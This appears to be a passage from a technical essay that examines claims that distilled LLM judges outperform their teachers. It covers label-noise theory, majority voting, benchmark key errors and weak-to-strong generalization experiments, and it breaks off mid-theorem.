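Rerunning the same version of the teacher gives a fairer baseline for the student, but that baseline can still be easy to match. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a distilled judge that passes or fails exam questions. Its teacher failed only 6.7% of the held-out questions, so a judge that passed every question would agree with the teacher on 93.3% of them. The teacher's agreement with itself across repeat runs ranged from 93.4% to 97.4%, which at the lower end is only 0.1 percentage points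 better than passing everything.

### The same students away from home

If a student had become a better judge than GPT-4, some of its advantage should carry over to other tests. Huang and colleagues looked for this on LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. One part contains ordinary pairs, while four adversarial sets contain pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished, for example longer or more fluent.

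| Judge | LLMBar, ordinary pairs | LLMBar, four adversarial sets | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 23.1–46.8% | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 16.5–42.6% | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 20.9–46.8% | 51.7% |
| Prometheus (7B on LLMBar, 13B on MT-Bench) | 53.0% | 17.4–32.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 93.5% | 64.2–76.6% | 66.9% |

All four fine-tuned judges scored below 50%, the score expected from chance, on every adversarial set in LLMBar, so their errors were not random. They consistently chose the polished wrong answer, much as the teacher in the train example favored visible working. GPT-4 also did worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones, but it chose the right answer most of the time. The gap between the fine-tuned judges and GPT-4 is smaller on MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations. The fine-tuned judges had trained only on single turns.

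Unfamiliar grading formats caused the largest drops in performance. JudgeLM-7B and PandaLM-7B had been trained to compare two answers, and when Huang and colleagues had them grade single answers on the Prometheus test, their correlations with the labels were only about 0.4. Prometheus had been trained to grade single answers, and when it had to choose between two on JudgeLM's test, it matched 24.58% of the labels. That figure rose to 54.24% when the researchers had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades. Much of the failure therefore came from the format rather than an inability to recognise the better answer.

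The fine-tuned judges had also largely stopped following new instructions. Auto-J was right on 58.3% of items when told to look only for factual errors in answers to questions, and on 59.6% with its usual general prompt, so the instruction had no useful effect. When asked to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned each model into a "task-specific classifier", a program that sorts one kind of input into one set of labels.

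These tests leave out JudgeLM-33B, the student behind the 2023 claim. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on deciding whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. This larger student also did poorly, judging 51.75% of items correctly, compared with 96.39% for GPT-4o. The format again explains some of the gap, because JudgeLM gives a score out of ten, which the researchers had to convert to a yes or no.

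The students are still useful on tasks similar to those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues estimated a student's confidence from the spread of its output probabilities, then sent GPT-4 the half of the items on which the student was less confident. On the PandaLM test, this raised JudgeLM-7B's accuracy from 68.17% to 75.08%, close to the 75.78% achieved by using GPT-4 for every item, with half as many GPT-4 calls.

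### xVerify and the richer key

Chen and colleagues also claim that a student with three billion parameters "surpasses GPT-4o in overall performance". They trained 14 students to check long answers to questions that have a known result. An answer may include several candidate results before the final one, so finding the final result is part of the task.

GPT-4o labelled every item twice, under two prompts that both asked it to reason first. People then labelled the harder mathematics items in the training set and any training item on which the two passes disagreed. They also labelled every item in the test set. The students therefore learned from better labels than a single GPT-4o pass would have given, and GPT-4o's own test answers were scored against labels that people had checked.

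| Judge | Test set (6,122 items) | Generalization set (6,468 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 96.39% | 96.18% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 96.95% | 95.92% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 97.27% | 96.23% |
| Best xVerify student on the generalization set, 14 billion parameters | 97.16% | 96.65% |

On the ordinary test set, which comes from the same pool as the training data, the three-billion-parameter student leads the verdict-only GPT-4o by about 54 items. On the generalization set, which draws on question collections the students had not trained on, it leads by about three items out of 6,468. Most of its advantage over the verdict-only prompt disappears on less familiar questions.

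The reasoning-first prompt represents the teacher better, because it is almost word for word one of the two prompts that produced the training labels. The student leads the teacher under this prompt by about 20 items on each set. The best of the larger students leads the verdict-only GPT-4o by about 30 items on the generalization set, but choosing it as the best of 14 students by their scores on that same set slightly inflates its lead.

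The annotators also followed rules that GPT-4o was never given. Suppose a multiple-choice answer names the right letter but copies the text of a wrong option. Under the annotators' guidelines, this answer is incorrect because the text takes precedence over the letter. GPT-4o is prompted to accept an answer that clearly indicates either the correct letter or the correct text, so its judgment can be marked wrong even when it follows the prompt exactly. The student gets the same prompt, but it could have learned the annotators' rule from the training items they labelled. A few dozen items like this would account for the student's whole lead on the test set.

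Even so, Chen and colleagues have better grounds for their claim than JudgeLM did, because they ran GPT-4o themselves, with two prompts, and people labelled every test item. Their results suggest that a small student can check final answers about as well as GPT-4o under these annotators' rules. That is valuable to anyone paying for the checks, but it is a weaker claim than saying the student surpasses GPT-4o.

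### Three items ahead of GPT-5.2

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (February 2026) seems to show another student overtaking a teacher. Together AI, which sells the fine-tuning service it used, reports that training raised the judging accuracy of gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 57.91% to 62.63%. GPT-5.2 scored 61.62%.

Neither GPT-5.2 nor any other model was the teacher. Together AI turned 1,498 examples from the public benchmark RewardBench 2 into 5,407 pairs of better and worse answers for training, and tested on another 297 examples from the same benchmark. The training data contained no verdicts. Each pair made the model more likely to write the better answer to a user's question and less likely to write the worse one. Together AI hoped that a model trained to write good answers would also recognise them.

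*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the labels did not originate as human preferences, although the post describes them that way. For the 475 factuality items, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. For the 450 safety items, GPT-4o graded the answers with rubrics. These two groups make up about half of the benchmark's 1,865 items. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, and people verified the mathematics labels after a majority vote. Model verdicts therefore entered both the training and the test data through the benchmark. A tuned model can learn the conventions behind those verdicts from the training data, while GPT-5.2 is tested without that training.

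The student leads GPT-5.2 by only three verdicts out of 297, with 186 correct (62.63%) to GPT-5.2's 183 (61.62%). Tuning moved the student from behind GPT-5.2 to just ahead of it, but the same tuning lowered another open model, Qwen3 235B, from 186 correct verdicts to 182, just behind GPT-5.2.

The scoring rule matters more than three items. Together AI ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. It attributes the many ties, which earned no credit, to judges whose verdict changed with the order.

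| Judge, before any tuning | Better answer | Worse answer | Tie | Score if a tie earns nothing | Score if a tie earns half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 186 | 63 | 48 | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 | 61.6% | 73.6% |

GPT-5.2 chose the worse answer on 43 items and Qwen on 63. If each tie counts as half correct, which is what a coin toss would earn on average, GPT-5.2 moves ahead by almost three points. Penalising a judge for being swayed by the order of the answers is reasonable, but the published score then combines consistency with correctness, and on this test that changes which model wins.

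The results on one group of items, called Focus, suggest a fault in the set-up. The four untuned judges averaged 10.13% on these items, which the post attributes to quality being subjective. But Malik and colleagues built the items by altering the user's prompt and collecting answers to the altered version, so the worse answers are off-topic by design. The language models they tested as judges scored between 73% and 92%, even though they had to pick the best of four answers rather than two. Focus items make up about a quarter of the benchmark, so whatever went wrong there could easily outweigh a lead of three.

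Errors in the key could outweigh it too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* lists six mislabelled safety items in RewardBench 2. In one, the response marked correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds, while an outline of a fan-made story is marked wrong. Safety had the fewest flagged items of the five subsets in that audit, so the benchmark contains at least 30 mislabelled items. A random sample of 297 items would include about five of them.

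## Can a student be more accurate than the labels it learned from?

A student can be more accurate than its labels if most of the teacher's mistakes are random, meaning that they vary from one sample to the next and can't be predicted from the item. Random errors have no pattern for the student to learn, so over many items the correct verdicts outweigh them. The student learns systematic errors as readily as any other pattern in the labels.

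Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, showed how well a network can learn from labels with random errors. They took 50,000 images of handwritten digits and changed each label to a random wrong digit with 50% probability. A small neural network trained on these labels misread 2.29% of new images, compared with 1.01% for a network trained on correct labels. With 80% of the labels wrong, the network still misread only 8.23%. The researchers changed the labels once, before training, so the network never saw the correct label for a mislabeled image and had to learn it from other images of the same digit.

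It could do so because the right label was still the most common one. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, an image of a 7 is labeled 7 one time in five, while each of the nine wrong digits appears about one time in eleven. But when a judge picks between two answers, all the teacher's mistakes fall on the one wrong verdict, so the right verdict is more common only if the teacher is right more than half the time.

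A simple learner shows how the averaging works when each item has a single label. Suppose a student decides a new item by a majority vote among the labels of the 15 most similar training items, which all have the same correct verdict, and the teacher's errors on them are independent. The vote is right 99.6% of the time if the teacher labels each item correctly 80% of the time, but only 5% of the time if the teacher's accuracy is 30%. Fitting one set of neural network weights to many similar items has much the same effect as this vote, amplifying whatever the teacher does more than half the time.

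### What the theory requires

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, work out when a learner can recover the true rule from wrong labels. Take an item $x$ with two possible verdicts, A and B. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the true verdict is A, which may be neither 0 nor 1 if careful people would split on the item. Let $\rho_A(x)$ be the chance that the teacher writes B when the truth is A, and $\rho_B(x)$ the chance that it writes A when the truth is B. The label is then A with probability

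$$\tilde\eta(x) = \eta(x)\,(1-\rho_A(x)) + (1-\eta(x))\,\rho_B(x).$$

The best possible judge chooses A whenever $\eta(x)$ is at least one half. A good learner with unlimited data has only seen the labels, so it chooses A whenever $\tilde\eta(x)$ is at least one half. Cannings and colleagues call this rule the corrupted Bayes classifier. For a distilled evaluator, the rule is to choose the verdict that the teacher gives most often on each kind of item.

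If the teacher flips every verdict with the same probability $\rho$, the formula reduces to

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\rho)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $\rho$ is below one half, both sides have the same sign, so the two rules make the same choice on every item. The student can then recover the true rule when 30% or even 45% of its labels are wrong.

Real teachers make more mistakes on some kinds of items than on others. When every item has a definite right answer, the paper's general condition simplifies to the teacher being right more than half the time on every kind of item, so a good average is not enough. A teacher that is right 80% of the time on each kind of item could produce a perfect student. If the teacher is instead always right on 80% of items and always wrong on the other 20%, its student will reach only 80% accuracy.

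When an item has no definite answer, lopsided errors can teach the student the wrong preference even if the error rates are well below one half. Suppose 55% of careful people prefer A. If the teacher turns a true A into a B 30% of the time, but a true B into an A only 10% of the time, just 43% of the labels are A, and the student learns to prefer B.

Contested items can also make the teacher's labels more useful than individual human ones. Cannings and colleagues prove that imperfect labels sometimes train a nearest-neighbour learner better than true ones. On an item where people split 55 to 45, one randomly chosen person's label matches the majority 55% of the time. If the teacher matches the majority 70% of the time, its labels are a better guide to the majority view than single human votes.

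The guarantee also depends on having enough data. For nearest-neighbour voting, randomly flipping a fraction $\rho$ of the labels multiplies the part of the error that comes from chance variation in the training labels by $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 6.25 when 30% of labels are flipped. The guarantee depends on the learner too. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of items belong to one class and 30% of the labels are flipped at random. The lowest error any rule could reach is 7.0%, and nearest-neighbour voting approaches this as the data grow. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits one bell-shaped cloud to each class, settles at about 8.6% by the paper's formula, because the flips make the rare class look like 34% of the data and blur the two clouds together. Language-model students are far more flexible, but that flexibility also puts them at risk of memorising individual wrong labels.

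### What random and concentrated errors do to a real student

Khan and Misri, whose small model Laya answers set questions about messages, tested the difference by treating Qwen's original labels as correct and deliberately replacing some of them in the training set with wrong ones. In some runs, they chose the wrong option at random. In another, they always chose the option that well-trained versions of Laya most often confused with the right one, so a block of questions about logging in was relabeled as questions about passwords.

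| Errors added to the training labels | Labels still correct | Laya's accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% |
| Random | 90.7% | 86.7% |
| Random | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| Random | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| Concentrated on the most confusable option | 80.6% | 79.4% |

Laya was 17 points more accurate than its labels when 39% of them had random errors, and three points more accurate when 19% did. With errors in 9%, it was less accurate than its labels, because it reached only 86.9% accuracy even when trained on clean ones. Training does average out random errors, but this makes a student more accurate than its labels only if the labels are less accurate than the student can be at its best.

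The concentrated errors lowered accuracy more than twice as much as random ones at the same rate, and they left Laya about a point less accurate than its labels. With only 2,818 training messages, wrong labels that agree with each other are harder for the correct labels to outweigh. In theory they should be harmless with enough training data, since the right option was still about four times as common as the wrong one. Each noisy row in the table is a single training run, and Khan and Misri found the confusable pairs by looking at the test items, which they say could exaggerate the harm.

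Even random label errors distort a student's confidence. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, shows that they pull the apparent odds of each verdict towards even. If 10% of labels are flipped, an answer with a 90% probability of being acceptable appears to have an 82% probability. A developer who accepts any answer that is more likely than not to be acceptable will make the same decisions, but one who requires the judge to be 90% sure will reject answers that deserve to pass. Laya's confidence shifted in the same direction. It was on average 6.6 points above its accuracy after training on clean labels, and 24.3 points below after training with 39% random errors, though part of that shift may come from Khan and Misri's use of faulty labels to calibrate its probabilities.

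### A proof that treats every label as a coin flip

*LLMAAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports students that beat their teacher and gives a short proof of why this should happen. The teacher was ChatGPT, and the students were versions of BERT, a much smaller language model, trained to find names in text or to identify how two people are related. People labelled the test sets, so the scores measure more than agreement with ChatGPT. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that it finds.

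| Test set | ChatGPT | Student, 500 random items | Student, 500 items it was unsure of | BERT trained on 100 human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese text | 70.7 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Names in English text | 81.3 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 77.9 |
| Relations between people | 73.8 | 76.4 | 80.8 | 74.3 |

The proof goes as follows. Suppose the teacher labels each item correctly with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half, and the student can represent any function. Training makes the student's probability $S$ for the correct verdict minimise

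$$-p\log S - (1-p)\log(1-S),$$

and the minimum is at $S = p$. Since $p$ is above one half, the student always picks the correct verdict.

The proof assumes that the teacher is right with the same probability $p$ on every item. If that were true of real teachers, a judge with 51% accuracy could train a perfect one. When the probability depends on the item, the minimum becomes $S(x) = p(x)$. The student is then right wherever $p(x)$ is above one half and wrong wherever it is below, even if the teacher does well on average. This is the same condition that Cannings and colleagues give.

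Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT answer at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable output instead of sampling at random. They acknowledge that this fixes the label for each item but argue that the labels are still "statistically random" across items. The proof still fails, because with fixed labels $p(x)$ is either 1 or 0, and a student that can represent any function reaches the lowest loss by reproducing every mistake.

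A less flexible student could still avoid some of the teacher's fixed mistakes if they are scattered among similar items that the teacher gets right. For example, on the question about the 14:50 train, the teacher preferred an answer with visible working and a wrong result. If the teacher makes this mistake on only a few such questions, for no discernible reason, a student that has learned to compare results will overrule those labels. But a student can't learn to correct the preference for visible working from the labels if the teacher shows it every time.

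So the proof doesn't explain the scores in the table, and averaging out ChatGPT's errors may have had little to do with them. Students trained on randomly chosen items averaged 75.26 over the three test sets, and ChatGPT averaged 75.28. The clear gains came from having ChatGPT label the items the student was least confident about. The researchers also used 100 human-labelled examples to choose examples for ChatGPT's prompts in the name-finding tasks and to weight the training items. BERT trained on those 100 examples alone beat ChatGPT on two of the three test sets. The researchers report that the students still came out ahead without the weighting, and a student's own earlier training can also contribute. None of this is evidence that ChatGPT's errors cancelled out.

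Some errors persist no matter how many times a model is resampled. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives at temperature 0 and repeats, in meaning, in all of 15 further random samples. Less consistent errors can also mislead a student. A teacher that is wrong in 70% of its samples on an item would give 15 wrong answers in a row only about once in 200 attempts, but its most common verdict would still be wrong.

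### The same win with opposite truths

Suppose a teacher is right 90% of the time on easy items and 30% of the time on hard ones, and the student learns whichever verdict the teacher gives most often. The student is then right on every easy item and wrong on every hard one. A developer compares the student's verdicts with a fresh set of the teacher's verdicts, and uses how often the teacher agrees with itself as the score to beat.

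The student matches a fresh teacher verdict on 90% of easy items. It matches on 70% of hard items, because both are usually wrong. Two separate teacher verdicts match on 82% of easy items ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) and 58% of hard ones ($0.3^2 + 0.7^2$). The overall match rates depend on the mix of easy and hard items.

| Measure | 80% easy items | 60% easy items |
|---|---|---|
| Student's agreement with a fresh teacher verdict | 86% | 82% |
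| Teacher's self-agreement | 77.2% | 72.4% |
| Student's accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Teacher's accuracy | 78% | 66% |

In both cases the student seems to beat its teacher by about nine points. It is actually two points more accurate than the teacher when 80% of the items are easy, but six points less accurate when 60% are easy, even though its apparent lead is slightly larger in the second case.

The student scores higher than the teacher in this comparison regardless of which verdicts are right. If $m$ is the probability of the teacher's more common verdict on an item, the student matches a fresh verdict with probability $m$, and the teacher matches itself with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. The difference, $(1-m)(2m-1)$, is positive unless the teacher is perfectly consistent or evenly split. True accuracy, however, does depend on which verdict is right. The student is 10 points more accurate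 than the teacher on each easy item and 30 points less accurate on each hard item, so their overall accuracy is equal when 75% of the items are easy.

A developer could get the student's advantage without training anything, by asking the teacher several times and taking the majority verdict.

| Teacher verdicts per item | Accuracy with 80% easy items | Accuracy with 60% easy items |
|---|---|---|
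| 1 | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 66.0% |
| 15 | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| Very many | 80.0% | 60.0% |

With very many votes, the teacher becomes as accurate as the student. In this example the teacher is more accurate than the student with only a few votes, because they remove most of its errors on easy items while it still sometimes gets hard items right. When 40% of the items are hard, going from three votes to 15 makes the teacher less accurate.

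The fair baseline for a student is therefore the teacher's majority vote over repeated calls, with both scored on independent labels. A student that beats a single teacher verdict but only ties the vote makes the extra calls unnecessary, which may be a good reason to use it. However, it hasn't corrected any errors that the vote would have left. If the student beats the vote, something other than averaging must have helped, such as human corrections in the label pipeline.

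The vote should cover whatever varied in the training labels. If the developer trained the student on both orders of each pair of answers, the teacher should judge both orders too. Running the teacher once at temperature 0 may not be enough. When a teacher writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, a run at temperature 0 follows only one line of reasoning, and its verdict may differ from the one most samples would reach.

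### A chess labeler at 106% of its teacher

A chess project from October 2026 produced almost exactly this situation. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a chess model that plays in whatever style a user asks for, such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". Training it required descriptions of how millions of past games were played. Gemma-4-31B, a large open model from Google, wrote a set of five descriptions for each of about three million sides (one player's part in one game), using the moves and a card of facts measured on the board. Labelling the remaining 22.3 million sides that way would have taken about 830 hours on a machine with four graphics processors. Badanin instead trained a student with one billion parameters, which labelled them in about 14 hours.

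Badanin measured how well the student copied its teacher by comparing the claims in their descriptions using Cohen's kappa, then subtracting the kappa for descriptions of two different games so that stock phrases wouldn't raise the score. A score of 100% means the student agreed with the teacher as well as a second run of the teacher did. The student reached 94% after an hour of training and 106% after a full pass through the teacher's labels. Badanin attributes the score above 100% to the student always writing its most probable text, which "gives the teacher's most likely claims without sampling noise", rather than to a better understanding of chess.

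The descriptions can be checked against the games themselves, without relying on the teacher. A program looked for five kinds of false claim: a sacrifice that never happened, an attack on a king that was under no pressure, a queen trade in a game where the queens stayed on, slow development when it was fast, and "never castle" for a player who castled. It flagged 4.7% of the teacher's descriptions and 4.5% of the student's. If the teacher's false claims had been occasional sampling errors, a student that writes only the most likely claims should have dropped most of them. The rate hardly changed, which suggests the false claims were part of what Gemma usually writes about such games, although similar rates don't prove that both models made errors on the same games.

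The copying was easier to see with a less accurate teacher. Badanin had also collected labels from Apertus, a Swiss open model whose descriptions were vivid but often mentioned sacrifices that never took place. The program flagged 18.2% of these descriptions. Students trained on a mixture of both teachers' labels learned to make similar errors, and 14 to 19% of their descriptions contained a false claim.

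Badanin then removed every set in which the program had flagged a description, which left 80% of Gemma's sets, and retrained the student on those. Its rate of flagged descriptions fell to 0.5%, about a ninth of the teacher's. This real improvement came from checking descriptions against the board rather than from averaging. But the same program chose the training data and scored the student, and it covers five kinds of claim. A student that has never seen a false castling claim will seldom make one, but it can still invent other things. Badanin found some evidence of this after adding the 42% of Apertus's sets that passed the check to Gemma's labels. There was no measurable gain in how well the student's claims fitted the games, because the other events that Apertus invented had also passed. The 0.5% rate is therefore evidence that the student beats its teacher on those five kinds of claim,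 but its accuracy on other claims is unknown.

### Models that outplay the people they imitate

The best demonstration that averaging can make a student better than its sources also comes from chess, where a model can be scored by its games against a fixed opponent instead of by anyone's labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site between human players below a certain rating. They then measured each model's rating over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program.

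The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. The gain disappeared at temperature 1, where a model plays each move with the probability it learned from human games. Zhang and colleagues prove that it must, because a model that reproduces the mixture of its sources gets their average result, which can't be higher than the best source's result. Lowering the temperature turns the mixture into a majority vote. If 40% of players find the good move in a position and the rest are spread over a dozen bad ones, the model plays the good move every time.

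Much of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some. A weak player can play sensibly for a long time and then ruin the game with one blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In positions that occur often enough to compare, these stronger players' moves varied less, so there was less to average away. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. They also say that the model removed errors and showed no sign of "novel abstract reasoning".

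*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested a more extreme case of averaging, using made-up facts about fictional people and places. The researchers simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writings answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones, so the right answer usually gets the most votes. The researchers caution that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a majority vote then produces the wrong answer.

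They also describe a way for a student to be more accurate than its labels that doesn't need errors to cancel. If experts write mostly about what they know, the training data contain more right answers than wrong ones on each subject, even when most experts don't know the subject. A developer with several teachers could use this by sending each teacher the items it grades best, but would need an independent measure of which items those are.

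A typical distilled judge has a single teacher, which provides less variety than thousands of chess players. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student can surpass a single noisy source, but their proof applies only when the source's mistakes are spread evenly over all the options. With two answers to choose from, such a teacher gives the right verdict except when it sometimes picks at random. The proof does not cover a teacher that favors answers that show their working.

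### Errors in the answer key

Noise in the test labels has different effects from noise in the training labels. Suppose people label the test items and get a share $\rho$ of them wrong, at random and without any connection to the judges. Each judge's expected score is then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \rho + (1-2\rho) \times \text{true accuracy},$$

which rearranges a lemma that Cannings and colleagues use. With 10% of the labels wrong, a student with 85% accuracy scores 78% and a teacher with 80% accuracy scores 74%. The five-point lead shrinks to four, but the order stays the same. Detecting the smaller lead takes roughly one and a half times as many items, so a developer can often make up for careless but independent labellers by hiring more of them.

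A small lead can be meaningful even when the answer key's error rate is larger than the lead. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can write code that runs within set limits of time and memory, has labels that are wrong about 16% of the time. The paper notes that a wrong label "is wrong for every model at once", so it doesn't change the gap between two models that give the same verdict on that item. Treating the errors as separate for each model would overstate the uncertainty of a gap by a factor of 1.8 to 3.

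All of this assumes that errors in the key are unrelated to the judges, which is often untrue in practice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% in the ImageNet collection of pictures. Most of the errors were systematic. On the mislabelled pictures, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. They had learned the labellers' habits from the training set, which raised their scores on the original test labels.

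Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on the full test sets, because wrong labels were fairly rare. But Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if the share of mislabelled pictures in ImageNet rose by just 6%, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Someone looking only at the original labels would still choose ResNet-50.

A distilled judge can benefit in the same way from a key that its teacher influenced. Suppose people label a test set after seeing the teacher's verdicts, and 10% of the final labels are wrong, mostly because someone accepted the teacher's mistake. A student with 78% accuracy repeats eight in ten of those errors, while a rival judge with 82% accuracy makes errors that are independent of the label errors. By the agreement formula for two-way choices, the student scores 84% (78 − 10 + 2 × 8) and the more accurate rival scores 75.6%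 (82 − 10 + 2 × 1.8).

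## Does weak-to-strong generalization show that students outgrow their teachers?

Averaging removes a teacher's random errors, but correcting its systematic errors requires knowledge that the labels don't contain. A student may already have that knowledge from earlier training. In that case the labels only have to convey what the task is, and the student can do it better than the teacher. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels ends up more accurate than the weaker model.

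The idea comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They couldn't test that directly, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the future system.

### Three models and one fraction

The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on true labels. The teacher then labelled a fresh set of items, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels. They called this the ceiling because it estimates how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

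They scored all three models on test items with true labels and calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR. For a student $s$, a teacher $t$ and a ceiling model $c$,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy}(s) - \text{accuracy}(t)}{\text{accuracy}(c) - \text{accuracy}(t)}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the ceiling. One of the paper's smaller experiments gives exact figures. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for two students built on DINO models, which had learned from unlabelled pictures.

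| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The second student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points. It is more accurate than the first but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. PGR measures the share of its possible gain that a student achieved, so it can't be used to rank students.

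### Judging was the hardest task

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks, such as science questions and sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
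| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some students close to their teacher in size |
| Predicting which chat reply people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The last task is reward modelling. A reward model scores a reply to a conversation, and developers use the scores to train chat models, so it is effectively a judge. If a teacher were right on 60% of pairs and the ceiling on 75%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 61.5%. Burns and colleagues say they can't explain why this result differs from those on the language tasks.

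The paper's remedies also worked less well for judging. One remedy, used on the language tasks, was a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another, passing labels up through models of intermediate size, helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

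PGR on reward modelling rose by 10 to 20 points when the researchers first trained the student to write the replies in the dataset, good and bad, without showing it which ones people preferred. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have gained more than familiarity with the task.

On the language tasks, much of the gain seems to come from knowledge the student already had. On many tasks, putting five correctly labelled examples in the largest models' prompts worked about as well as fine-tuning them on true labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks to complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. If the two models' errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of items, well above 75%.

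*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical study of learning to estimate rewards, assumes that the strong model already knows the relevant features from pretraining. For a distilled judge, the student's score before training is therefore an important baseline, because without it nobody can tell whether the student learned to judge well from its teacher or already could.

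### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the labels should produce a perfect copy of the teacher and a PGR of zero. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes a similar objection to more recent methods, arguing that a student trained to match its teacher can at best reach the teacher itself or a target derived from it. Any gain therefore depends on the student failing to match the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

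The students in the 2023 experiments copied many of their teachers' errors. Their agreement with their teachers was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy, which is the warning sign from the agreement formula. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when training data are limited.

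Longer training made the copying worse. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training item once. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. A developer without true labels can only stop when agreement with the teacher is highest, which on the language tasks gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping by the true labels.

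In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical setting. When data were abundant, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could undo the improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, and its bounds tie the student's performance to the teacher's quality.

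How much a student copies depends on what kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers for a set of science questions from simple classifiers on one model's internal features. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and gained little. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random mistakes to the labels of an easily copied teacher, and the student removed the added mistakes but was only about as accurate as the original labels.

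In the most extreme test, every prompt included the teacher's verdict, presented as someone's opinion, followed by a question about what the model thought. This made copying the teacher trivial, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Distilled judges don't get such a hint, but many train on the teacher's written reasons, unlike the students in the 2023 experiments. In the train example, the teacher's reason nearly states the rule behind its mistake. Written reasons might make a teacher's systematic errors easier to copy, though none of these experiments tested that.

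### When the student must win

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student has to beat its teacher. Their theorem uses misfit, which is how far the trained student's outputs differ from the labels it was trained on. For numerical grades, let $D(a,b)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of grades. With $s$ for the student, $t$ for the teacher and $y$ for the truth, the theorem states that

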